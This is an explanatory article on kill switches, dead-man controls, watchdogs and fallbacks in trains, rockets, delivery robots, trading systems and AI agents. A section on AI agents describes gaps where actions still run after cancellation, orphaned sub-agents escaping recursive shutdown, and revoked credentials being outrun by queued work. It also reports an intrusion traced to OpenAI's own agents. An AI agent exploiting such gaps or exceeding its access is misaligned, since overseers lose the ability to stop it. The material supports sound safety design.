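# Time-limited overrides and automatic fallbacks in autonomous systems

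## What overrides, dead-man controls and fallbacks are

Overrides, dead-man controls and fallbacks are safeguards for machines and software that act on their own. An override lets a person stop the machine or take it over. A dead-man control stops the machine when the person in charge lets go, falls asleep or dies. A fallback is what the machine then does by itself, which can range from cutting the power to finding somewhere to park. Lawn mowers, trains, chemical plants, spacecraft, self-driving cars and AI agents have such safeguards.

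The *controlled system* is the machine or software that acts on its own within limits someone else has set. The *overseer* is the person, organisation or device entitled to override it, and an *override* is any action from outside that replaces or halts what the system would otherwise do. One machine can have several overseers. According to NEDO's *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024), Japan's rules for delivery robots require an emergency-stop device on every robot and let police officers stop or move one that is seriously endangering traffic. The industry's own safety standard adds remote monitoring. In chemical plants, "override" has nearly the opposite meaning. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* lists it beside "bypass" and "defeat" as a way of switching a safeguard off.

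A safeguard *trips* when it activates. The fallback follows and should end in a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, and the ISO definition in FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) use "fallback" more broadly, to include a driver taking back the wheel. The narrower sense, which covers only the machine's own response, is more useful for comparing cars with robots and software. SAE International calls an automated car's safe state the "minimal risk condition", but the name has just changed. A drafting proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), brought "mitigated risk condition" into a table of the draft UN regulation on automated driving. The following month a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles, according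 to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Stopping on a signal and stopping on silence

A *kill switch* stops a system when it receives a command, while a *dead-man control* stops it when an expected sign of human attention fails to arrive. On a modern American push mower, for example, the operator has to keep squeezing a lever against the handle, and the blades must stop within three seconds of letting go. Locomotive drivers have a similar pedal or handle. Computers use a *heartbeat* for a related purpose. It is a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still present and working.

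Suppose a delivery robot's mobile connection drops while it is travelling down a street. If the robot has only a kill switch, it keeps going. The supervisor can't send it a stop command, and its software can't tell a broken link from a supervisor who sees no reason to stop it, because no command arrives in either case. If the robot depends on a heartbeat, it stops shortly after the link breaks, whether or not anything was wrong on the pavement.

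If a server sends the heartbeat automatically, the beats continue while the supervisor is asleep, and they prove only that the server and the network are working. A true dead-man control needs some act from the supervisor. That is awkward for a business like Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 sidewalk delivery robots, because its costs depend on one remote supervisor overseeing several deliveries at once, and one person can't hold down a lever for each robot.

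Engineers face the same choice when they wire industrial safeguards. In a "de-energize-to-trip" circuit, current flows during normal operation and the safeguard activates when the current stops. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* explains that engineers use this design because a power loss, a cut cable, a dead controller or an interrupted signal will then lead to the safe state. The design also suits the way circuits usually fail. According to All About Circuits, an electronics textbook, broken connections and blown fuses are more likely than any other type of fault, and EIT says that, as a result, safe failures have traditionally outnumbered dangerous ones. An ordinary emergency-stop button is a kill switch wired this way. Pressing it interrupts a current, so a broken wire also stops the machine.

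A lost signal has to trigger the safe response, though, and it is easy to design a system that does the opposite. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), from the engineering manual of Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), gives the example of a heater whose transmitter reports temperature as air pressure, with high pressure meaning hot. If the air line fails, the pressure falls, and the controller adds heat as if the temperature had dropped. The high-temperature alarm does not sound. A low-pressure alarm would detect a sudden break but miss a slow leak. LANL prefers a transmitter that works in reverse, with high pressure meaning cold, so that a lost signal registers as dangerous heat.

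### The cycle of states

These safeguards tend to move the system through a common sequence, whatever triggers them: normal running, warning, fallback, halt and restart. A robot similar to Serve Robotics' robots can illustrate the sequence, though the timings used here are invented.

In normal running, the robot carries a pizza down a wide pavement and receives a heartbeat signal from the supervision centre every half second. If the signal stops for one second, the robot enters the warning state, where it slows to walking pace and tries a second mobile network while an alert appears on the supervisor's screen. If the signal returns during this state, the robot speeds up again, and the only harm is a later delivery.

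They do not return, and at three seconds the safeguard trips and starts the fallback. The right fallback depends on where the robot is. If it is on the pavement, it pulls over to the edge. If it is halfway across a road, it should finish crossing, because stopping in a traffic lane is not safe. Once stopped, the robot is in the halted state, with its brakes on and its lights flashing. A stop command from the supervisor could have halted it more directly, without a warning state.

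Restart is a separate state because a returning signal does not prove that the danger has gone. The link may be back, but a child may now be sitting on the lid. In this example, the robot stays put until the supervisor has looked through its cameras and released it, or a member of staff has walked over. Similarly, LANL warns that many industrial controllers offer several ways to restart when power returns, and that some combinations of settings could cause unexpected and unsafe operation.

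### The time budget

A safeguard that works perfectly but slowly is no use. The *time budget* is the time between the start of a fault and the harm, and three things have to fit inside it:

detection time + decision time + response time < time from fault to harm

Each industry has its own name for the right-hand side. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines process safety time as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Car engineers call nearly the same thing the fault tolerant time interval, and Texas Instruments, which makes chips for both industries, treats the two as similar. *Configuring the safety program*, a Siemens manual, requires a safety function's maximum response time, not just its average, to be shorter than the process safety time.

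Take a robot travelling at 18 km/h, the top speed that Serve Robotics gives for its current model. That is 5 metres per second. Its forward sensors fail 15 metres short of a glass bus shelter, so if nothing intervenes it hits the glass in 3 seconds. The other figures are made up, but not outlandish. The robot's own computer notices the missing readings in 0.3 seconds, takes 0.1 to select braking, and needs 2 seconds to brake to a halt at 2.5 metres per second squared:

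0.3 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.4 seconds, which is less than 3

Now leave the job to a remote supervisor. Video delay and noticing take 1.2 seconds, deciding takes 0.8, the command takes 0.2 to travel back, and the brakes are no better than before:

1.2 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 2.0 = 4.2 seconds, which is more than 3

The robot hits the shelter at a little over 2 metres per second. (Adding up times is somewhat pessimistic for braking, because a slowing robot covers less ground. Measured by distance, there are 2 seconds to spare before the brakes must bite, where the sum allows only 1. The supervisor, at 2.2, is too late on either count.)

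At 6 km/h, the Japanese limit, the same 15 metres take 9 seconds to cover, and the supervisor's total falls to about 2.9 seconds because braking is much shorter. Communication delay also matters less at lower speeds. In a draft text on remote driving, Soliton Systems counts image delay and control delay as extra stopping distance. At 5 metres per second, each fifth of a second of delay adds a metre.

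In practice, less time is available than the formula suggests. A fault can go undetected between two checks, so Texas Instruments ties the frequency of checks to the fault tolerant interval. In a chemical plant, the safeguard often cannot act until a measurement crosses its trip point, so only the time left after that crossing is available for the response. The timeline in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) shows the time before and after the crossing separately. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time, and describes it as a judgement about how much caution is enough. The robot's own computer would not meet this rule, since it takes 2.4 seconds out of 3.

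The end of the budget can also be uncertain. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), car makers can record precisely when a fault occurs, but they currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. A budget calculated to the millisecond may therefore depend on someone's judgement of, for example, when a swerve becomes dangerous.

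### Tripping too late and tripping without cause

A safeguard can fail by tripping too late or not at all when something is wrong, or by tripping when nothing is wrong, which is called a *false trip*. With the same equipment, reducing one type of error usually increases the other.

For example, if the network randomly loses one in a hundred of the robot's heartbeats, sent twice a second, a safeguard that trips on a single missing beat will stop the robot needlessly about 72 times an hour. If the safeguard waits for three missing beats in a row, that drops to about once in 140 hours. But a real loss of supervision then goes undetected for an extra second, in which a robot at full speed travels another 5 metres. Real networks tend to lose beats in bursts, for instance when a robot passes behind a building, so waiting would prevent fewer needless stops than calculated here.

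The same tradeoff occurs in hardware. *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes a pipeline with two shutoff valves in a row. Either valve can stop a leak by closing, so the pipeline can still be shut off if one sticks open. If each valve fails to close once in a hundred demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten thousand. But oil flows only when both valves are open, and adding the second valve roughly doubles the rate of false closures.

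Engineers sometimes choose not to trip a system on loss of signal because a false trip would do too much harm. Instrumentation Tools explains that a deluge valve, which soaks part of a plant with water to fight a fire, waits for a positive signal because otherwise one loose cable would drench equipment that is still electrically live. A false trip can also be more than a nuisance where the safe state is safe. An engineer posting in the forum discussion *Energize to Trip (ETT) SIFs* raises the argument that a plant is most dangerous during startup and shutdown, so every needless trip adds two risky periods. The engineer also reports a claim that circuits that need power to trip can earn the same safety rating as those that trip when power is lost, if the wiring is monitored and there is a backup power supply.

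Better equipment can ease the trade-off. LANL describes a controller that uses the middle reading from three transmitters, so one transmitter failing high or low neither hides a danger nor causes a false alarm. This requires two more transmitters and the selectors to compare them. A sidewalk robot has less room for extra equipment, and its designers still have to decide whether imperfect sensors make it stop working out of caution or break the rules, a question posed in *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces*.

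### When stopping is not safe

A *fail-safe* system can stop without doing harm, as most of the systems described so far can. LANL defines it as one that reaches a safe state, and remains safe, when it or one of its components loses its activation energy. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working, at least for a while, because stopping at once would do harm.

Speed is a large part of the difference. Ahti Heinla, technology chief of the delivery-robot company Starship, says in ASME's *Using Robots to Deliver the Goods* that a robot at 4 mph on the sidewalk can stop within inches, but an autonomous car at 70 mph on a freeway cannot. SAE International's definitions reflect this. A Level 3 car, which drives itself but relies on a human to take over when it asks, must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 car must reach its safe state without human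 help, and may do so in a "limp-home mode" with reduced speed or steering. Fail-operational designs generally need spare sensors, power or computers, because the equipment that carries out these last manoeuvres must keep working despite the fault that made them necessary.

Whether a system is fail-safe depends on the situation. The delivery robot is fail-safe on a quiet pavement but needs to be fail-operational for the ten seconds it spends crossing a road. A stop that is harmless for one vehicle can also cause harm when a whole fleet stops at once. In December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power outage and, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center, slowed the emergency services.

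### Why have an override at all?

An override is useful because the controlled system may be wrong, but it is also risky because the overseer may be wrong or absent, or someone may impersonate them.

Two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters two days apart one March. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* quotes the chief executive of Serve Robotics as saying that three internal sensors failed at the same moment in the first crash. An alert human with a fast enough link might have prevented it. In the second, a vice president of Coco Robotics blamed both dull light, which made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator's decision to steer through the shelter to get around a post. Both accounts come from the companies involved, but Coco had no obvious reason to invent a mistake by its own operator.

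A bystander can also act as an overseer. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that after a collision in Jersey City that injured a cyclist, an Avride delivery robot appeared to leave the scene until a bystander stopped it. That was presumably a good override, but if any passer-by can stop a robot, so can a thief, and people far from the street could forge a remote command. Serve Robotics uses encrypted links and authentication to keep out unauthorised users. Such checks can also lock out a genuine supervisor whose password has expired. How strict they should be depends partly on what the command can do. A forged stop might only delay a sidewalk robot's delivery, but it could halt a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

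## Kill switches: stopping on command

A kill switch works only if someone notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the control. The command must then arrive at a device that can cut the power or apply the brakes, and that device must work. Even then, the machine keeps moving until it has lost its kinetic energy.

An emergency stop can fail because nobody presses it, even when all the equipment works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a subway station near Boston, where an escalator caught the clothes of a man who had fallen at its foot, and his shirt began to choke him. Cameras recorded people walking past for over twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button nearby. A member of staff eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. Because an emergency stop depends on a person recognising the hazard, machine-safety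 standards treat it as an addition to guards and automatic interlocks, never as a substitute.

Large rockets carry a *flight termination system*, usually explosive charges that destroy the rocket if it strays. The journalist O'Callaghan describes several cases in the magazine *Aerospace America*. In 2017 a safety officer destroyed a Rocket Lab Electron after losing contact with it. The company later traced the lost contact to a programming error in equipment on the ground, so the officer had followed the procedure but with bad information. In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B crashed close to a village, killing six people by the official count but perhaps hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but according to a retired US Air Force officer, China chose not to fire it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

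### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once.
- **Category 1** uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A Category 0 stop is probably the safest kind for a small drill, but cutting the power does not by itself stop anything that is already moving. The delivery robot from the previous section, travelling at 5 metres per second, stops in 5 metres if it brakes under control at 2.5 metres per second squared. If it loses power and coasts, slowing at perhaps 0.3 metres per second squared, it rolls for more than 40 metres. Designers of amusement rides solve this problem with brakes that need power to stay released, so cutting the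 power applies them.

Category 1 suits heavy or fast machinery that motors can slow down better than friction can. But it relies on the motor controller for a few more seconds, and the controller may be what has failed. Designers often add a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving.

In a category 2 stop the motors stay powered, which lets a robot arm hold a heavy part in the air while someone checks it. But a fault in the controller could then set the arm moving again, so an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

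### Why the button stays down

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. The device must also latch, which means that once someone presses the button, it stays in and the stop command lasts until a person deliberately releases that same button, usually by twisting or pulling it.

Without the latch, the stop command would end when the person let go of the button, and someone who has just seen a colleague's sleeve go into a roller will need that hand to help. People who arrive later can also see which button is latched, and so roughly where to look for the problem.

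Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only allows a restart, which requires a separate start command. The person at the button often can't see the whole machine, and a colleague may be inside it clearing a jam. If releasing the button started the rollers, a passer-by who reset it to be helpful could kill someone.

European machinery law contains the same rules and adds that engaging the button must always trigger a stop, since people could otherwise see a latched button and wrongly assume the machine had stopped. The law exempts hand-held tools, as well as machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The regulation that replaces the current directive in January 2027 keeps the requirement and the exemptions.

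### Keeping the stop path separate

Suppose the red button on a delivery robot sends a message to the main computer, which then stops the motors. This design is cheap to build and works well in a demonstration. But if the computer freezes while the motors are running, it can't process the message, and the robot keeps moving down the pavement even if someone presses the button repeatedly.

A stop button that depends on the main software is unreliable in an emergency, because a frozen or faulty computer is one of the main reasons for pressing it. If half of all real emergencies are software faults of this kind, the button fails in half of them, even if it passes every test on a working robot. Engineers therefore send the stop signal by a route that bypasses the main software, either straight to a relay that cuts the motor power or through a small separate safety controller. The main computer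 can still receive a copy of the signal so that it can record the stop and shut down properly.

Flight termination systems conventionally have their own batteries and electronics for the same reason. O'Callaghan describes a Titan IV launch in August 1998 in which an exposed wire short-circuited the guidance computer about 40 seconds into the flight, and the rocket went out of control. Ground operators could still fire the termination system, and did so at 45 seconds.

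### Starship, April 2023

Separate equipment is not enough if the part that carries out the stop is too weak. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket on top of its Super Heavy booster for the first time. The vehicle left its expected path, and its onboard safety system issued a destruct command, according to a letter from the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2023). The vehicle broke up after what the letter calls an "unexpected delay".

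The letter does not give the length of the delay, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, discussed it nine days after the flight. MyRGV (2023), a Texas news site, puts the delay at roughly 40 seconds and reports that Musk called this "way too long". The whole flight lasted just under four minutes.

SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected, so the system had detected the problem, made the decision and delivered the command, but the explosion didn't tear the tanks open. Musk thought the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord, and that the denser air lower down had probably helped break it up. O'Callaghan attributes the breakup mostly to the atmosphere.

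Starship's system was automatic, which is meant to save time. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while an onboard computer takes milliseconds. On this flight, the few seconds saved were trivial compared with the 40-second delay that followed. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and nobody was hurt, but the same fault just after launch, with the rocket heading for spectators, could have been a disaster.

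The flight also shows why a stop should be confirmed by its physical effect. The detonators had fired, but the rocket was still in one piece. The equivalent mistake for a robot is to report a stop when the relay opens, without checking that the wheels have stopped.

### The switch that has already failed

Most kill switches go unused for years, and they can break without anyone noticing. The contacts inside a relay can weld together, so pressing the button no longer cuts the current. The button can also work loose from the contacts behind it. Engineers call such a fault a *dormant failure*, because it has no effect until someone needs the switch. A circuit that trips when it loses power will reveal a broken cable immediately, but not welded contacts, because the current keeps flowing as usual.

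The way to find such faults is a *proof test*, in which someone operates the switch on purpose and checks that the machine stops. Suppose the switch fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every τ hours finds and fixes any fault. At *t* hours after a test, the chance that the switch has already failed is about λ*t*. That chance climbs from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so on average it is half of λτ:

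average chance of failing when needed ≈ λτ/2

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, the switch fails about once in 11 years on average. With yearly tests, τ is 8,760 hours and the switch has about a 4.4% chance of failing when needed. With monthly tests, τ is about 730 hours and the chance drops to about 0.37%. The formula slightly overstates the risk, and the exact figure for yearly tests is nearer 4.3%. These percentages are averages over the time between tests. The risk grows as the next test approaches, and on the day before a yearly test there is a more than 8% chance that the switch has already failed.

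If the machine has a second, independent switch and someone tests both once a year, the average chance that neither works is only about 0.26%. This is higher than the 0.19% given by squaring 4.4%, because both switches are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, shortly before the test.

These calculations assume that the test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test checks only that the relay clicks, and misses one fault in ten. The missed faults remain until someone replaces the switch after ten years. Over the decade, they alone contribute an average of 4.4%, and the total is about 4.7%. The quick monthly test is then slightly worse than a thorough yearly one.

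Engineers cannot thoroughly test a flight termination system on the rocket that is about to fly. They have to test the parts and infer the rest, and Starship's first flight suggests that the inference about its tanks was wrong. More frequent tests of the detonators would not have helped, because the formula covers parts that wear out or break at random, and a charge that is too small is a design flaw. The FAA says the 63 corrective actions in SpaceX's accident report include further analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

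### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to stop

On 1 August 2012 an order router at the American broker Knight Capital began flooding the stock market with unwanted orders. The router's job was to split up customers' share orders and send them to exchanges. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 small customer orders had turned into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

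The error occurred because a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. An old function on that server started running again and kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded.

The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders. The account where the stray trades piled up did have a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. The main risk-monitoring screen depended on people watching it. It raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volumes were high. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

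Knight lacked guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system more than it lacked information. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the error, though Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and people generally did not read them. Senior staff saw the positions building up when trading began, but without guidance on when to disconnect, the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

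Knight could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. Doing so would have had a cost, since the router handled about 1% of trading in listed US shares, but Knight could have weighed that cost in advance and written down a threshold for disconnecting. Stopping the router did not undo the trades it had already made. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it had not meant to sell. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first case under the rule on market access. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

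### Stop points in an AI service

Knight owned every server involved, but an AI agent's work may be spread across several companies' computers, and there are more places to stop it. The agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out through a tool such as an e-mail account or a database, and the result goes back to the model.

| Where the operator stops it | What ends | What may carry on |
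|---|---|---|
| Inference (running the model) | New decisions by that agent | Actions it has already handed to a tool |
| Credentials | Requests that use the revoked password or token | Work that a service has already accepted, and other credentials created earlier |
| Tool access | Actions through the blocked connection | Jobs already running, and actions by any other route |
| Sub-agents | Work by every helper that receives the command | Helpers that the command does not reach |

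Stopping inference is the most obvious choice, but actions already under way can still finish. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In each framework, it found at least one set-up in which an action took effect after the run had been reported as cancelled. This usually happens because the framework runs a slow tool on a separate thread that it cannot interrupt. Cancelling stops the framework from waiting for the tool's result, but the tool keeps running and still sends the e-mail or captures the payment.

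Pausing had a similar flaw. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one point where a human had to give approval. Actions that depended on the approval did wait for it. But all 577 actions that the framework had scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, before a human could block them. These tests used small scripted programs with no language model. They show that the flaws exist, but don't measure how often a working agent would encounter them.

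Khan's remedy works on the same principle as the relay on the robot. A separate program outside the framework must approve each action before the action can take effect, and after a cancellation the program rejects them all. It blocked every violation in Khan's tests and added about a millisecond per action. However, Khan designed both the program and the tests, and the guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

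### A laboratory agent's emergency stop

Cutting off an agent's tools leaves the model running but prevents it from acting. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency stop of this kind, built for an agent that runs chemical measurements at a Toronto laboratory. The agent chooses samples, submits them to an instrument that separates and identifies molecules, and interprets the results.

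The emergency stop withdraws the agent's permission to act on its own, refuses new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent. It holds until a human deliberately releases it, like a latched button. It does not interrupt a measurement already under way. Letting the run finish is probably sensible when the instrument holds a fifth of a microlitre of sample, but it would be a poor choice for a robot pouring acid.

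At one point in the trial, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher. Other software checks refused or deferred 12 of its requests, including one to use the instrument before a human had enabled it. Nobody used the emergency stop, so the physical trial provides no evidence that it works. The check for an active stop runs in the agent's own process, before a request is sent to the instrument's computer. The model cannot skip that check, but a bug in the process might cause it to be skipped. A second check on the instrument's computer would guard against this.

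### Recursive shutdown

Agents can start other agents and hand them parts of a task. If an operator then shuts down only the first agent, the others may keep working with nobody in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends *recursive shutdown*, in which an agent that coordinates others passes the stop command on to them when it is shut down.

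Passing a stop command down the tree works well as long as every agent is healthy enough to relay it. Suppose an agent starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three, making 40 agents in all. If one of the first three helpers has crashed when the command arrives, the 12 agents below it never receive it. An agent could also start a new helper just after passing the command to its existing ones, so the system should block new helpers before it sends the command.

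Reid and colleagues also recommend two backups that don't depend on the stop message getting through, though they give no test results for either. One is a time limit on each agent's life, after which an orphaned agent shuts itself down. The other is a cap on how many sub-agents can run at once and how much computing and outside access they can use, which limits the damage done by any that keep running. Both are easiest to apply where one organisation runs all the agents, because a company can't simply order another company's agents to stop.

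### Why there is no single plug

The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, but a large agent system has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so turning off one server leaves the others running. Software vendors have responded by offering stops that differ in scope. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it.

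Permission to act can be spread across several computers, just as the computation can. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes a reservation with an outside service and leaves a message in a queue for a remote worker program. The operator cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and complete the reservation. Credentials that expire automatically would shorten the time in which this can happen, but only if the worker checks them again.

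Killing the worker as well may be wrong, because it could be doing legitimate work for someone else. Zhu and Wang propose a more selective procedure. The operator first records a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new permissions under the old authority. Every service that could carry out an action then blocks requests that depend on that authority and reports which ones it had already accepted. Finally, a coordinator compares the messages sent between services with those received, to check that none is still in transit. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting alone cannot change it to a success.

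In the tests, three runs that used only a cancellation or a cut-off let a scheduled action through. Runs that also had the barrier blocked it, even after a restart. The method depends on cooperation from outside services, but the tests involved no real ones. If a service offers no way to block or check on old requests, the operator cannot confirm that everything has stopped.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and now requires staff to pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. It told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

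## Dead-man controls and watchdogs: stopping on silence

A dead-man control is meant for the case where the only person who could press a kill switch has fainted. Its designer has to choose a sign of attention that an inattentive person won't produce by accident, and then decide how long the machine should wait once the sign is missing.

### From the held handle to the timed alerter

The simplest dead-man control on a train is a sprung handle or pedal that the driver has to hold. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes at once. But the device detects only force, so a driver who is asleep with a foot on the pedal still holds it down.

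An *alerter*, also called a vigilance control, requires the driver to take a new action periodically. If the driver does nothing before a timer runs out, an alarm sounds. If the driver still does not respond, the alerter makes a *penalty brake application*, which stops the train. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) describes the aim as checking that the driver is vigilant and able to do the job.

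The US rule, 49 CFR 229.140, has applied since January 2017 to most leading locomotives that run faster than 25 mph. According to the text on FindLaw, the alerter must have a manual reset, but ordinary driving must also restart the timer. The rule lists six actions that can restart it, including moving the throttle, working the brakes and sounding the horn, and at least three of them must work at any time. A busy driver may therefore rarely hear the alarm. On locomotives that entered service after early June 2013, a visual warning must come on at least five seconds before the audible alarm.

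The interval depends on the train's speed:

interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The setting must be within 10 seconds of the formula's result. Below 20 mph, the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds, because the formula would allow eight minutes between checks at 5 mph.

At 60 mph the formula gives 40 seconds, and at 80 mph it gives 30. The train covers the same distance in both cases. At *v* miles per hour it travels *v*/3600 miles each second, so between checks it travels

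(*v* ÷ 3600) × (2400 ÷ *v*) = 2/3 mile

or about 1,070 metres. The 10-second tolerance is generous at high speed. At 80 mph a legal interval can be anything from 20 to 40 seconds, which is 0.44 to 0.89 miles.

If a driver passes out just after touching the throttle, the train travels much further than that before it stops. At 60 mph, an alarm lasting, say, ten seconds adds a sixth of a mile, and a heavy freight train may need another mile or more to stop. An alerter therefore doesn't protect against running past a red signal half a mile ahead. It limits how long a train can run without a capable driver, and other equipment has to deal with any hazards the train meets in the meantime.

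Before a locomotive leads a train out of its first terminal, the crew must let the timer run out and check that the brakes come on. This proof test covers the whole chain, from the timer to the brakes.

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the requirement would cost about $4.5 million over 20 years and save about $2.3 million through fewer accidents, both at a 7% annual discount rate. Both figures are small, probably because most freight locomotives already had alerters.

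### The German Sifa

The German *Sifa*, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* or "safety driving circuit", combines the held pedal with the timer. In the common version, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly every 30 seconds. If it stays down for longer, for example because a dead weight is resting on it, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds for a few seconds, and then the brakes stop the train.

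Because the interval is fixed, the distance between checks grows with speed. A train at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, and one at 160 km/h covers about 1,330 metres, whereas the American formula allows 1,070 metres at either speed. Sifa therefore checks the driver more often than the American rule requires below 80 mph (about 130 km/h) and less often above it. Another version of Sifa accounts for distance as well as time.

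People can keep up a regular action out of habit even when drowsy. East Germany had several serious train accidents in which the driver had fallen asleep but the pedal was still being operated. Its railway then introduced a version of the control with a light that comes on at random times and distances, which the driver has to acknowledge by pressing a button. A half-asleep driver is much less likely to respond to an unexpected light than to keep up a familiar rhythm.

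### Waterfall, 2003

On 31 January 2003, a train from Sydney carrying 47 passengers and two crew overturned on a curve near Waterfall, New South Wales, killing the driver and six passengers. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated soon after leaving Waterfall station, possibly because of a heart problem. The train kept accelerating at full power, to about 117 km/h. The curve's speed limit was 60 km/h, and the train would overturn there at about 110 km/h.

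The driver could keep the brakes off with either a twist handle or a foot pedal. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, and pressing too lightly or too hard applied the emergency brakes. The driver weighed about 118 kg, and the investigators concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal in the middle.

Three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a simulator to test whether an unconscious driver could hold the dead-man pedal in place. Some of the tests were then repeated on a real train. A person weighing more than 110 kg could hold the pedal without trying, with both feet forward. Someone of the driver's build could do it with one foot and crossed legs.

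Measurements on the crashed train and five others help explain why it was so easy. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it set took only 39 to 54, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg object. Once a conscious driver had set the pedal, about half as much force was enough to hold it. The specification set no minimum for the holding force.

The railway had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors reported that the weight of a driver's legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer could not reproduce the effect at first, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Several risk studies followed, but nobody corrected the fault.

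Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging the stick of a signalling flag between it and the desk. The investigators found matching wear marks in the crashed train and in all 29 other cars they sampled. In eight cars, someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, and there was no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever used a stick.

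The dead-man equipment passed its tests after the crash. Before the crash, drivers had checked it every day, and every 90 days an engineer had pressed the pedal until a light came on. These tests showed that the pedal responded to a foot but could not show what it would do if the driver were unconscious, so testing more often would not have helped.

The manufacturer's lawyers argued that nobody can design a dead-man pedal without limitations. That is probably true of any control that needs only a steady force, which a leg, a stick or a bag can supply. The signal should be hard to produce without attention. A repeated movement is better than a constant push, and a response to an unpredictable light is better still. But a more demanding signal gives drivers more reason to bypass it. Drivers had complained that the Sydney controls caused something like repetitive strain injury, so making them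 more comfortable might also have improved safety.

The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver's last likely action, applying full power. The NSW Ministry of Transport concluded that a speed-sensitive vigilance control, already fitted to some other trains in the state, could have prevented the accident by slowing the train by at least 10 km/h. An alerter that followed the American formula would have had little time to work. If the train accelerated steadily from 40 to 117 km/h, it would have taken about 55 seconds to cover two thirds of a mile, leaving about 15 seconds for the alarm to run its course and the brakes to take effect.

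The investigators did not regard a timer as a complete substitute for a dead-man control, because a train could reach a different curve before even the shortest vigilance cycle ended. A working pedal stops the train sooner, but a timer can stop it even if the driver's foot stays on the pedal. The train also had a guard at the back who could apply the emergency brakes, but the guard had not been trained to recognise a runaway train and realised what was happening only when the driver failed to brake at the usual place.

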